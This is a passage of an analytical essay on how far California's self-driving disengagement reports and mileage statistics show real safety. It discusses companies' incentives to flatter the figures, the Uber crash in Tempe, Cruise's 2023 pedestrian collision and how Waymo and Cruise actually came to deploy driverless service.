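The last row shows how far a fleet that really is 20% better would have to drive to have an 80% chance of passing a test at the 95% confidence level. Smaller improvements take even longer to establish. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the distance is 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

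4brad's *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argued that the study claimed only that road testing would take too long to be enough on its own, though some readers took these numbers to mean that nobody could ever test a self-driving car. The article also noted that a car ten times safer than people would need much less driving, although the first cars on sale would not be that good. The table supports the view that a company can learn something about crashes in a few million miles, and a large one can learn about injuries, but no test program before deployment could settle the question of deaths.

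In July 2026 Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, that shows a rate of no more than one notable incident every 127,000 miles. People have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so average human drivers would cover 380,000 miles without a reported crash almost half the time. The comparison is rough because a notable incident is not the same as a reported crash, but Tesla's record would look much the same whether its cars were somewhat safer than human drivers or somewhat less safe.

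The human death rate should also come from the same kind of driving the fleet does. Kalra and Paddock counted deaths on all roads and in all vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate was about 20 times the average. A fleet that drives only on highways should be compared with the lower highway rate. At Templeton's figure of one death per 180 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 540 million miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

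### New software weakens the evidence

All of these calculations assume that the chance of an event is the same for every mile. Zhao and colleagues point out that companies update their cars and move them to new places during testing, and both change the chance of failure.

Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo reported in early 2026, and receives new software every four weeks. Each version drives 16 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three shows only that the version's death rate is at most one per 5.3 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. By the time the fleet has driven 275 million miles, it has gone through 17 versions, and most of the evidence is about software no longer in use.

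Some of the miles driven before an update should still count, since most updates probably leave most of a car's behavior alone. Zhao and colleagues add that a car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop when the main software fails. If engineers leave the backup unchanged, and it catches most dangerous failures, the overall failure rate may stay fairly steady while the main software changes. But counting all the old miles in full is too generous, because an update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had. Zhao and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the assessor states how the old and new failure rates are likely to be related and the calculation weights the old miles accordingly.

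They also think the RAND method ignores useful evidence from before the road tests, such as simulations and checks of the backup system. Their method starts from a limited belief, such as the developers' 90% confidence that they have met their safety goal, and makes the assumptions least favorable to the car about everything else.

This can greatly reduce the driving required. A developer might be 90% confident, before any road test, that its car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, about 69 million miles without a death would then make it 95% probable that the car is no deadlier than human drivers. If the developer were only 50% confident at the start, the car would need 273 million miles without a death, almost the same as RAND's figure. The reduction depends on how well the developer can justify its initial confidence, so an outsider would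 need to see the evidence for that confidence too.

### Attempts to correct the figures

Several researchers have tried to draw more reliable conclusions from disengagements. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) models two years of California reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox. It estimates each company's disengagement rate over time, adjusting for how much each car drove so that a company doesn't seem to improve just because it drove less. It also gives a margin of error, which helps separate real trends from noise.

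It does not adjust for the kind of road, because the state had no data on miles by road type. Over the two years, Waymo had 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles, or one every 12,100, and Cruise had 154 in 1.3 million, or one every 8,300. With counts this large, luck is unlikely to explain the difference. But Cruise was testing in San Francisco, while Waymo's California testing was then mainly in Silicon Valley. The difference therefore doesn't show whose software was better, and more miles would have made the rates more precise without making the comparison fair.

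Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, collected the missing information themselves, using a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on the University of California, San Diego campus. A logging device recorded the vehicle's position, its speed, and every switch between self-driving and manual control. From this they calculated the average distance and time between interventions, and how far the safety driver drove before handing control back. They sorted the roads into four types: freeways, regular roads, private test roads, and "dynamic" roads such as alleys and walkways shared with pedestrians. They also mapped where the interventions happened.

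The vehicle drove itself for 89.9 kilometers and needed an intervention every 380 meters on average. The average was 414 meters in the summer and 283 in the fall, when students were moving in and the paths were busier. A reader who saw only those two numbers might have thought the software was getting worse. The map showed a problem that engineers can examine directly, a cluster of interventions at a row of metal posts that left about 11 centimeters of clearance on each side of the vehicle.

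Logs this detailed would have fixed the worst problem with California's data by letting anyone compare city streets with city streets. The miles would still have needed careful sorting. Even on a single campus, shared paths and alleys made up 22% of one mail route and 58% of the other, though the routes were of similar length. The paper's table of results splits the rate by season but not by type of road, so it's unclear whether a different mix of routes contributed to the drop in the fall. The same safety driver also made every intervention on campus, whereas California's data came from dozens of companies, each with its own drivers and its own rule for which takeovers to report. Even a rate for city streets alone would therefore have mixed different kinds of event.

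## Find out who gains from the number

A clear count over well-described miles can still mislead if the people who produce it want a particular result. Their self-interest is a good guide to where they are likely to make flattering choices, though it doesn't make the figure false. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves extra weight.

### Waymo's change of mind

When California released the reports for 2016, Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* announced that the company's rate of "safety-related" disengagements had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles. It charted the two rates and said this "four-fold improvement" reflected more capable software and hardware. The rates covered every reportable disengagement, though many readers would have taken "safety-related" to mean that a person had rescued the car. Takeovers that Waymo judged necessary for safety had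 fallen by only 19%.

Waymo publicized the figure again in February 2019, when the rate had halved to 0.09. It wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. It also wrote that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing", because each one revealed a problem to solve. Both statements are reasonable, but together they let the company present either a fall or a rise in the rate as good news.

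A year later Waymo had its best figure yet, about 13,200 miles per disengagement, but it rejected the metric. It posted on Twitter that disengagements do "not provide relevant insights" into what its system can do, according to Claims Journal. Kyle Vogt of Cruise said it was a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial deployment. Chris Urmson, then running Aurora, called them a misguided benchmark of progress.

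Waymo's lead had shrunk in the meantime. Cruise's miles per disengagement rose 134% in 2019 to 12,221, which left Waymo only 8% ahead. The year before, Cruise's figure must have been about 5,200, less than half of Waymo's. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had passed them both with six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050, according to figures Hawkins collected in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. This fits the suspicion that companies like a metric while they are winning, but it also fits the possibility that Waymo had simply recognized that the metric was poor.

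The other two critics' motives are easier to judge. Vogt attacked the metric just after Cruise's figure had more than doubled, but Cruise stood to gain from any measure that gave credit for hard streets, because it did all its California testing in San Francisco. Aurora did badly in the table, with a disengagement every 95 miles, so Urmson had an obvious motive to criticize the metric. But he had given much the same warning in 2016, while he was directing the project with by far the most miles and one of the best rates. I would give the 2016 warning more weight than the 2020 one.

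Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid and others "disingenuous", because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. They were complaining about missing context that they could have supplied themselves.

### What a good ranking was worth

Every year, reporters and bloggers used the state's reports to rank the companies. Safe Autonomy (2020), a blog on self-driving car safety, described a "horse race" in which pundits named a leader and the leading companies pointed to their low rates. The blog found it hard to blame anyone for this because the companies were so secretive.

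Even people who knew the numbers were flawed used them. Hawkins, who covers transportation for The Verge, quoted an analyst who called the reports "effectively meaningless", then listed the latest rates company by company. Brad Templeton called disengagements a "messy" statistic in a 4brad post that also picked out Waymo and Cruise as the only companies whose numbers suggested real capability.

It is harder to show that investors relied on the figure. Bryant Walker Smith told Hawkins that if he only wanted "easy legitimacy for prospective investors", he would register in California and never test. Safe Autonomy described a hypothetical company whose next funding round might depend on its disengagements. Neither named an investor who had based a decision on the figure.

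A lot of money was at stake. Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, claimed that self-driving rides could be a $1 trillion market in the United States, and some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion. But investors evidently didn't need a disengagement rate to think highly of a company, since Tesla's valuation was rising on optimism about its technology when all it had reported for the year was a single 12-mile drive. The rate may have mattered more to start-ups with no other evidence of progress, though this is a guess.

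### Four ways to improve the figure without improving the car

A company can reclassify events, choose easier miles, discourage its drivers from taking over, or disclose selectively. The evidence that companies did these things varies a lot.

Apple openly changed which disengagements it counted. According to 4brad, it reported every type, including ordinary software warnings, for the first half of its 2018 reporting year, then only significant ones. Its miles per disengagement rose from about one in the 2018 report to about 118 in the next. Apple also cut its test driving by 90% between the two reports, so it may have changed its roads as well, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the hundredfold gain came from better software. I see no sign that Apple meant to deceive anyone, and the narrower count was probably closer to what the state had asked for.

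Robbie Miller, a former manager at Uber, made a broader accusation in a study that The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) describes. He alleged that companies inflate their miles per disengagement to appear more advanced than they are. Safe Autonomy gives a hypothetical example of how this could happen by degrees. A company decides to report a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would have hit something. That sensibly excludes a pedestrian whom the car would have missed by 10 feet, but it also excludes one whom the car would have missed by an inch. (Google's filter was not this strict, since it counted many takeovers with no simulated contact.)

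Outsiders can look for warning signs such as a sudden jump in the monthly figures or vague labels. The law firm Fenwick (2020) found that Toyota's research institute described almost all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement". Other companies reported "planned" disengagements, which could mean that engineers had deliberately caused a fault, or that they expected the software to fail because it was so immature.

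**A company can improve its figure by choosing easier miles.** In one week of March 2017, Uber's cars in Arizona averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on Scottsdale Road and 1.3 miles on a loop at Arizona State University, according to a performance report that Anand describes in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Uber could have nearly doubled the average for its Scottsdale Road cars by moving them all to the loop, without changing the software.

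The claim that companies moved cars for this reason rests mostly on accusations. Vogt complained about easy demonstrations and, as Jalopnik reported, listed the methods he had in mind: avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians, restricting where passengers get in and out, and limiting the maneuvers a car will attempt. Some people in the industry accused competitors of gradually making their miles easier so that the figures would look like progress, according to Fenwick, but neither account names the companies accused.

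The best-documented case of a carefully chosen route is a publicity event. In October 2016 Otto, Uber's self-driving truck division, hauled beer 120 miles along a Colorado highway with the driver in the back. Anand found from a state planning document that Otto had practiced on that route for 16 hours a day for a month. Otto went ahead with the event after five runs in a row, 625 miles in total, without an intervention. By the rule of three, that shows only that the truck needed an intervention no more than once every 208 miles on that highway. State troopers also surrounded the truck during the event.

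Readers could check whether a company's reported disengagements had shifted from city streets to freeways. If they had, the company might have moved more of its driving to freeways, but the same pattern would appear if its cars had improved only on city streets.

**Discouraging takeovers** is the most worrying of the four, and the hardest to see from outside. Urmson told Claims Journal that if a company or the public judges the cars by their disengagement rate, drivers will feel pressure and hesitate to take over. Safe Autonomy describes a hypothetical case in which a test car is about to run a red light late at night. The safety driver, who has orders to keep the numbers looking good, sees no cross traffic and doesn't intervene. Neither source reports that this has actually happened.

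Crashes offer a partial check, since companies testing in California had to report each collision within 10 days. If takeovers per mile fall sharply while crashes per mile stay the same, the drivers may be waiting longer to take over. But Fenwick counted only 24 collision reports in the whole state in roughly the first half of 2020, and in nearly all the accidents another vehicle had rear-ended the self-driving car. One company's crashes would be too few to show much. It is more useful to ask what the company tells its drivers to do and what it pays them bonuses for.

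**Disclosing selectively.** In December 2016, on the first day of Uber's trial in San Francisco, one of its cars ran a red light. Uber blamed human error. Two months later, the New York Times reported that the car had been driving itself (Anand and Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*).

A company can also disclose selectively without saying anything false. Smith said a company could look good by driving "a ton of easy freeway miles" in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. Readers can guard against this by listing the measures a company publicizes each year and asking about any that disappear. They should also ask for the same measure everywhere the company tests. Arizona did not require Uber to publish its figures, and the public learned them only through leaks.

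### Uber's target and the crash in Tempe

By March 2018 Uber's cars were struggling to meet the company's target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to about 100 pages of internal documents that The New York Times obtained. The cars had trouble in construction zones and beside tall vehicles, the Phoenix television station 12 News reported. In a March 13 email to colleagues, Miller wrote that drivers were having to take over every one to three miles and that the cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to Smart Cities Dive.

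Both 12 News and Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* compared Uber's target with Waymo's figure of about 5,600 miles in California, which is 430 times as high. That comparison greatly exaggerates the gap, because Uber's count could include a driver taking the car back at the end of a trip, while Waymo left out its routine switches to manual driving. If Waymo's cars made 5,000 routine switches in the 352,000 miles they drove in California in 2017, they went about 70 miles between switches of any kind. Uber would still have been far behind, but by a factor of five or more rather than hundreds.

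Uber told Time magazine that miles per intervention did not measure how safe its testing was. It said that without context the number could be "one of the least useful" of the many it tracked, according to a forum post, *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance*. Uber was right, but the statement is odd because the company had made the number a target.

The people running the project had reasons to want better numbers. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the project. He planned to visit in April 2018, and the company hoped to start a self-driving service in Arizona by December. Seven current and former employees told Business Insider that the project's leaders feared for their jobs and wanted to impress him with a smooth ride. A November 2017 planning document for a big year-end demonstration allowed only one "bad experience" per ride,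 such as a hard jolt. Some employees could also earn bonuses for hitting milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had those bonuses and that it had since ended them.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

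| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", discarding its record of her movement at each change |
| 1.5 | It places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It predicts a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a programmed one-second delay on emergency braking begins |
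| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the wheel, which switches off the self-driving system |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Its safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and in a log of interventions those minutes would have looked good until the driver touched the wheel.

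Uber's measures could have contributed to the crash in several ways, and the evidence for each is different. The driver wasn't watching the road, which rules out the simplest one, that she saw the danger but held back from intervening to protect the figure. Uber also hadn't paid her to avoid interventions. She had earned a performance reward at the end of 2017, but according to Uber it depended on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

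The push for a smooth ride may have affected the car's braking. Two days after the document on bad experiences went out, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency, Business Insider reported. The timing is suspicious, and one employee pointed out that gentler responses could also make the ride smoother. But the engineers' stated reason was that sudden maneuvers could endanger other drivers, and they thought the safety driver would handle real emergencies.

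Uber gave the NTSB a similar reason for the one-second delay, saying that false alarms would otherwise cause needless extreme maneuvers. After the delay, the software would brake firmly only if that could still prevent a collision, and in Tempe it could not. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms at its new top testing speed of 25 miles per hour. The old design had therefore given up some protection unnecessarily, at least at low speeds.

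The link to miles driven is stronger. In the fall of 2017 Uber went from two people in each test car to one, over the objections of some employees. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's task, logging events, simple enough for the driver to do. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the miles that two drivers could log. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining driver and removed a layer of safety.

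Uber may not have needed the miles. Miller wrote that the company could cut its fleet by 85% without slowing development, because the cars were already collecting more than enough data. The Verge (2018) relayed speculation by The Information, a technology news site, that the project's leader, Eric Meyhofer, had overemphasized miles driven as a sign of how advanced the software was.

None of the NTSB's findings mentions a target for miles or interventions. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers, and failure to guard against complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber rarely reviewed the video from its driver-facing cameras, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

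The NTSB noted that complacency tends to grow as failures become rarer, so a rise in miles per intervention is a reason to watch the safety drivers more closely. In Tempe, the driver looked away for long periods even though failures weren't rare. The test route was an 11-mile loop, so a car that just met the target of 13 miles per intervention would have needed one nearly every lap.

Uber came close to admitting that its metrics had been part of the problem. It released a safety report in November 2018 alongside an outside review, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018). The report discussed how to measure performance. According to Business Insider, Uber wrote that some of the ways it had tracked progress before the crash had created "perverse incentives". If managers focus too much on miles without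 human help, employees may feel pressure not to take control even when they should. The admission deserves some weight because it was embarrassing. But it is about incentives in general, and after a death a company might find it easier to blame a metric than its managers.

I think the 13-mile target probably did not directly cause the crash. It was one of several signs that the project's leaders wanted visible progress, and the wish for more miles was very likely one reason the second person was taken out of the car.

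### Did publishing the figures do harm?

In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), Brad Templeton argued that California should stop collecting the reports because they measured the quality of prototypes, when the public's real interest was in the safety of the tests. A prototype that needs constant help is no danger if an alert person is supervising it. But a company that wants a better figure has a reason to make that person slower to intervene. In *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (2021), Templeton wrote that safety drivers should not be afraid to take over "because of some government report".

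Templeton had worked on Google's project until 2013 and owned some Google stock, as he acknowledged when a reader challenged him. Those ties are relevant, but his argument doesn't depend on them. Safe Autonomy reached the same conclusion and recommended that governments collect measures of how safely companies test, such as crashes, though it said better measures would be hard to devise. Templeton suggested charging companies two or three times the usual cost of a crash in the early years, which would penalize harm directly. When a reader asked whether any safety measure could avoid perverse incentives, he agreed that it was very hard.

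But the reports were the public's only regular source of information about the industry. Consumer Watchdog praised the DMV for requiring and posting them. It said the public knew nothing about tests in other states except for "the occasional tragedy".

Uber's history supports this defense more than it supports Templeton's argument. Uber set its target for Arizona, a state that did not publish disengagement figures, and the strongest pressure there came from executives who wanted to save their project. Ending California's reports would not have removed that pressure. A public report might even have helped, because an Arizona official who saw a takeover about every mile and a collision every 15,000 miles would have had reason to ask how Uber supervised its drivers. Templeton could fairly answer that Uber chose this measure partly because the whole industry judged itself by it, and that California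 helped make it the standard. I find that plausible, but I don't know of direct evidence for it.

The critics' proposed replacements would have given the public different amounts of information. Urmson wanted the DMV to talk regularly with the companies and with other agencies, which would have informed officials but left everyone else with less information. Vogt suggested reviewing large volumes of raw video, and promised that Cruise would publish a fair comparison with human drivers once its cars were ready for deployment. Smith preferred detailed public summaries of testing, with context, but Hawkins noted in 2020 that no company had released one. Pete Kelly, of the research firm LMC Automotive, wanted policymakers to specify when a safety driver should take over and to require fuller descriptions of what the car did.

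I think Kelly's proposal is the best of these, because it keeps the public record and leaves companies less room to choose what they count. But it would not have fixed the incentive that worried Templeton. To fix that, the state would also have needed to publish a measure that gets worse when safety drivers wait too long to take over, such as traffic violations and near misses from the cars' own recordings.

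## Check the trend against actual deployment

Most people who followed miles per disengagement wanted to know which companies would remove the driver, and when. Enough time has passed to check how well the figure predicted either. Waymo's figure improved for five years and then got much worse, yet the company later built the country's largest driverless taxi service. Cruise's figure roughly doubled every year until the company lost its permits over a single collision.

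### Waymo's rate stopped falling as its service grew

The table shows Waymo's disengagements per thousand miles in California alongside what it was doing without a safety driver anywhere in the country. Each reporting year ends in November. The 2019 and 2020 figures come from The Robot Report, and the 2021 figure comes from Hawkins, in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*. The 2023 and 2025 figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

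| Year | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement | Driverless operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.80 | 1,244 | |
| 2016 | 0.20 | about 5,000 | |
| 2017 | 0.18 | 5,595 | Tests begin near Phoenix |
| 2018 | 0.09 | 11,017 | |
| 2019 | 0.076 | 13,219 | Some Phoenix passengers ride without a driver |
| 2020 | 0.033 | 29,945 | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix |
| 2021 | 0.126 | about 7,900 | |
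| 2022 | about 0.06 | about 17,000 | Staff rides begin in San Francisco |
| 2023 | 0.058 | 17,311 | Driving begins in Los Angeles |
| 2024 | above 0.052 | below 19,234 | San Francisco and Los Angeles open to everyone |
| 2025 | 0.052 | 19,234 | Austin and Atlanta open |

Waymo's disengagement rate fell steadily up to 2020, dropping 24-fold in five years, or halving about every 1.1 years. At that pace, it would have been 0.017 disengagements per thousand miles in 2021. A line fitted through all six points on a logarithmic scale is slightly flatter, with a halving time of 1.2 years, and gives 0.019. A reader in early 2021 could reasonably have expected about 0.018, or one disengagement every 55,000 miles, but the actual rate was seven times as high.

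Chance can't explain a miss that large. At the projected rate, Waymo would have had about 41 disengagements in its 2.3 million miles, but it reported 292. The 2020 rate may have been a little low by chance, because it came from only 21 disengagements. Its 95% range is 0.021 to 0.051 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and even the top of that range is less than half the 2021 rate.

Waymo told Hawkins that the rate rose because it had added a new vehicle to its fleet, the electric Jaguar I-Pace. IDTechEx, a market research firm, suspected the cyclists, pedestrians and dense traffic of San Francisco, where Waymo had moved much of its testing. To see what either explanation would require, suppose Waymo drove as many miles under the old conditions as it had in 2020, and again had 21 disengagements. The remaining 1.7 million miles would then account for 271, or one every 6,200 miles. That is about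 five times the old rate, and roughly Waymo's California rate in 2017. It seems plausible for a new car in a much harder city, though Waymo published nothing that would confirm it.

Waymo had warned about this in February 2021. It had just reported the best figure in its history, but it wrote on Twitter that the rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance". Its reason, quoted in The Robot Report, was that the testing program covered different vehicles, software, places and objectives. Waymo ranked first at the time, which makes the warning more credible, and the next year's figure supported it.

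The old trend never resumed. By 2025 it would have brought the rate down to between 0.001 and 0.002, and the actual rate was 25 to 38 times higher. It was also still worse than in 2020. Yet according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by researchers who compared the crash rates of driverless cars and people, this was when Waymo's driverless service took off:

| City | First year of driverless miles | Miles that year | Miles in 2024 |
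|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.03 million |

Waymo drove more than 500 times as many driverless miles in 2024 as in 2020. The two trends probably diverged because the reports came to cover mostly driving that still needed a safety driver. Once Waymo's cars could handle a district alone, the company had less reason to test there with a person aboard, and miles in the public service dropped out of the reports. The remaining miles mostly involved new vehicles, new software and new places. A company that keeps expanding could report a flat rate indefinitely, because its testing keeps moving to driving its cars haven't yet mastered.

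Even if the trend had continued, a forecaster would have needed to know what rate was good enough, and no one did. One natural guess would have been that cars could go driverless when disengagements became as rare as human drivers' reported crashes, about one every 526,000 miles. Starting from Waymo's 2020 figure, the trend would have reached that level in mid-2025. By then Waymo had opened in five cities and was reporting about one disengagement every 19,000 miles.

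The companies also didn't remove their safety drivers at any consistent disengagement rate. Waymo began driverless tests near Phoenix in late 2017, when it was reporting one disengagement every 5,595 miles in California. Cruise began in San Francisco in December 2020, at one every 28,520 miles. Waymo had just reported its worst rate in four years when it started driverless rides for its staff in San Francisco in March 2022.

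The first service also opened in Arizona, which published no such figures. Claims Journal reported in early 2018 that Waymo had almost halved its self-driven miles in California while expanding in Texas, Washington and in Arizona, where it planned to launch. Waymo drove about 2 million miles in 2017, including 352,000 in California, and 6 million in 2018, including 1.2 million in California. California's reports therefore covered about a fifth of Waymo's driving and none of its driving in Arizona.

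### Cruise had the best record of any large fleet

Cruise's miles per disengagement rose every year, from about 5,200 in 2018 to 12,221, 28,520, 41,700 and nearly 96,000 in 2022. This was an 18-fold improvement in four years, with almost all of the driving in San Francisco. The 2022 figure came from nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles, so its 95% range is wide, from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles. Even the bottom of that range is well above Waymo's figure for 2022.

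The company was also expanding. It opened driverless rides to the public in February 2022 and began charging for them in June. In a December filing with the CPUC, Cruise (2022) said it had driven over 600,000 miles without a driver and completed over 10,000 driverless rides, more than 4,000 of them paid. It described its approach as "measured", starting in simple surroundings and gradually increasing the scale and complexity.

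There were already signs of trouble that didn't involve a safety driver taking the wheel. One night in June 2022, nearly 20 Cruise cars clustered at a San Francisco intersection and blocked it for two hours. A Cruise employee wrote anonymously to the CPUC that the company regularly lost contact with its cars. The city recorded 28 emergency calls about failed self-driving vehicles between late May and early September that year. Its fire department counted 39 cases of Cruise or Waymo cars getting in the way of emergency crews in the first half of 2023. City officials asked the CPUC to refuse the companies' requests to expand, but on August 10, 2023, the commissioners voted 3–1 to let both run paid driverless taxis across San Francisco at all hours. Later that month, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet.

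At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market Streets and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car swerved and braked but hit her too, then stopped. While she was underneath, it tried to pull over to clear the road and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour. It stopped again with a tire on her leg.

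The next day Cruise met the DMV. According to the DMV's suspension order, Cruise showed a video that ended at the car's first stop and did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and then asked for the full recording. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the complete video several times. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for public operation, and the CPUC suspended its taxi permit the same day. Cruise stopped its service nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars in November. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month.

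Investigators mostly sided with the regulators about the disclosure. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired, concluded in January 2024 that the suspension resulted largely from poor leadership at the company. That September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, fined Cruise $1.5 million for failing to disclose that the pedestrian had been seriously injured. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 and absorbed its staff to work on driver assistance for privately owned cars.

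The collision alone does not fully explain that decision. Cruise lost $561 million in the first quarter of 2023, months before the collision, and most of its $30 million in revenue came from sources other than rides, such as interest. A profitable company, or one with a more patient owner, might have recovered. Cruise was still adding cities until October, but it never resumed a driverless public service.

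Cruise's last full report to the state, for the year to November 2023, listed no disengagements in 583,624 miles with a safety driver, according to The Robot Report. By the rule of three, that suggests at most one every 195,000 miles, much better than any rate Cruise had shown before. The Robot Report noted that it was unclear why Cruise and two other companies had reported none. Even if the count was accurate, it covered only driving with a safety driver. The collision happened in Cruise's driverless testing and service, which included over 2 million test miles that year.

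### Other companies near the top

Baidu led the table for 2019 and did not appear in it the next year. Argo AI came fifth in 2020 and closed in 2022, after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. AutoX came third in 2020 and first in 2021. According to Cities of the Future's *Waymo and Zoox Lead the Way in AV Testing*, AutoX reported a perfect record in 2023, but by 2024 WeRide was the only Chinese company still testing driverless cars in California, and it drove them less than 500 miles. Geography and politics explain much of this, since Chinese companies had a large market at home. Still, anyone using the tables to predict which companies would offer a service in California would have been misled.

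Zoox, which Amazon owns, shows that a company can lead on miles per disengagement while doing far less driverless testing than a competitor. It ranked tenth in 2020, with 1,627 miles per disengagement. In 2023 it ranked first among companies that reported any disengagements, with 177,602, about ten times Waymo's figure, but that was based on only four disengagements. Zoox drove 11,263 test miles in California without a safety driver that year, compared with 1,188,928 for Waymo.

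Nuro makes the self-driving system for a robotaxi that Uber plans to offer. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog called it frightening that Uber would deploy cars with such results, but the group had a reason to choose an alarming number, because it was also fighting an Uber ballot measure that would limit passengers' and victims' access to lawyers. Nuro should explain a fall of two-thirds, but Waymo's rate worsened by even more in 2021 while it was preparing to go driverless in San Francisco.

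### What decided deployment

A disengagement report describes the moment when a person takes over. A driverless car has to handle the next few seconds or minutes by itself, and the Cruise car failed to do so after its collision. Few human drivers could have avoided a pedestrian thrown into their lane, but almost any would have known not to drive on afterwards. With a safety driver aboard, the car would probably have stayed at its first stop, and Cruise would have reported one disengagement. Stopping can also be the wrong response, as it was when a power failure darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on December 20, 2025, and many Waymo cars stopped where they were and jammed major intersections.

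Test fleets are also too small to encounter many of the situations that matter to a large service. In 2026 Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars because some had driven into closed freeway construction zones. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it’s going to crash*, relays a count of six incidents in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, so there was roughly one incident every 2.7 million miles across all types of road. Waymo's test cars in California drove 3.3 million miles with a safety driver in 2025. At that rate, they would have had about one such incident that year, which would have been easy to miss in a report with 174 entries.

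Sullivan objects, correctly, that construction isn't rare on a freeway. This makes the case more instructive, because a situation that is routine for people can still cause a car to fail, but only in a few particular arrangements of cones and signs. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, has estimated that around 95% of disengagements and accidents happen in situations that people find entirely ordinary. Engineers therefore can't just list strange events and work through them.

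The number of people remotely supporting each car also matters. Cruise's remote assistants were helping its cars every few miles, and the count included none of that help. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos quotes Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving work, as saying that driverless taxi companies haven't really removed the person but have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". Karpathy admitted he didn't know the full extent of it. If a company needs too many of these people, its cars may be safe but its business won't work.

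Even with few remote staff, a driverless service costs a great deal before it earns much. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2024 that each Waymo vehicle cost over $120,000, and the company also pays for depots, cleaning, charging and mapping. Waymo could keep going because its owner, Alphabet, and outside investors put in $5.6 billion in October 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026. General Motors and Ford gave up while their technology was still improving.

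Finally, regulators have to trust the company. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programs responsible. A rate per mile averages over such crashes, but officials responded to each one and to what the company told them about it. Regulators can also withdraw permission for one kind of driving while allowing the rest, as California did when it barred driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

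Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying safely at scale takes more than better AI. The remark is partly salesmanship, since he was criticizing competitors who rely on a single AI system for the whole task, but the history of Cruise supports it.

### The case that the tables were informative

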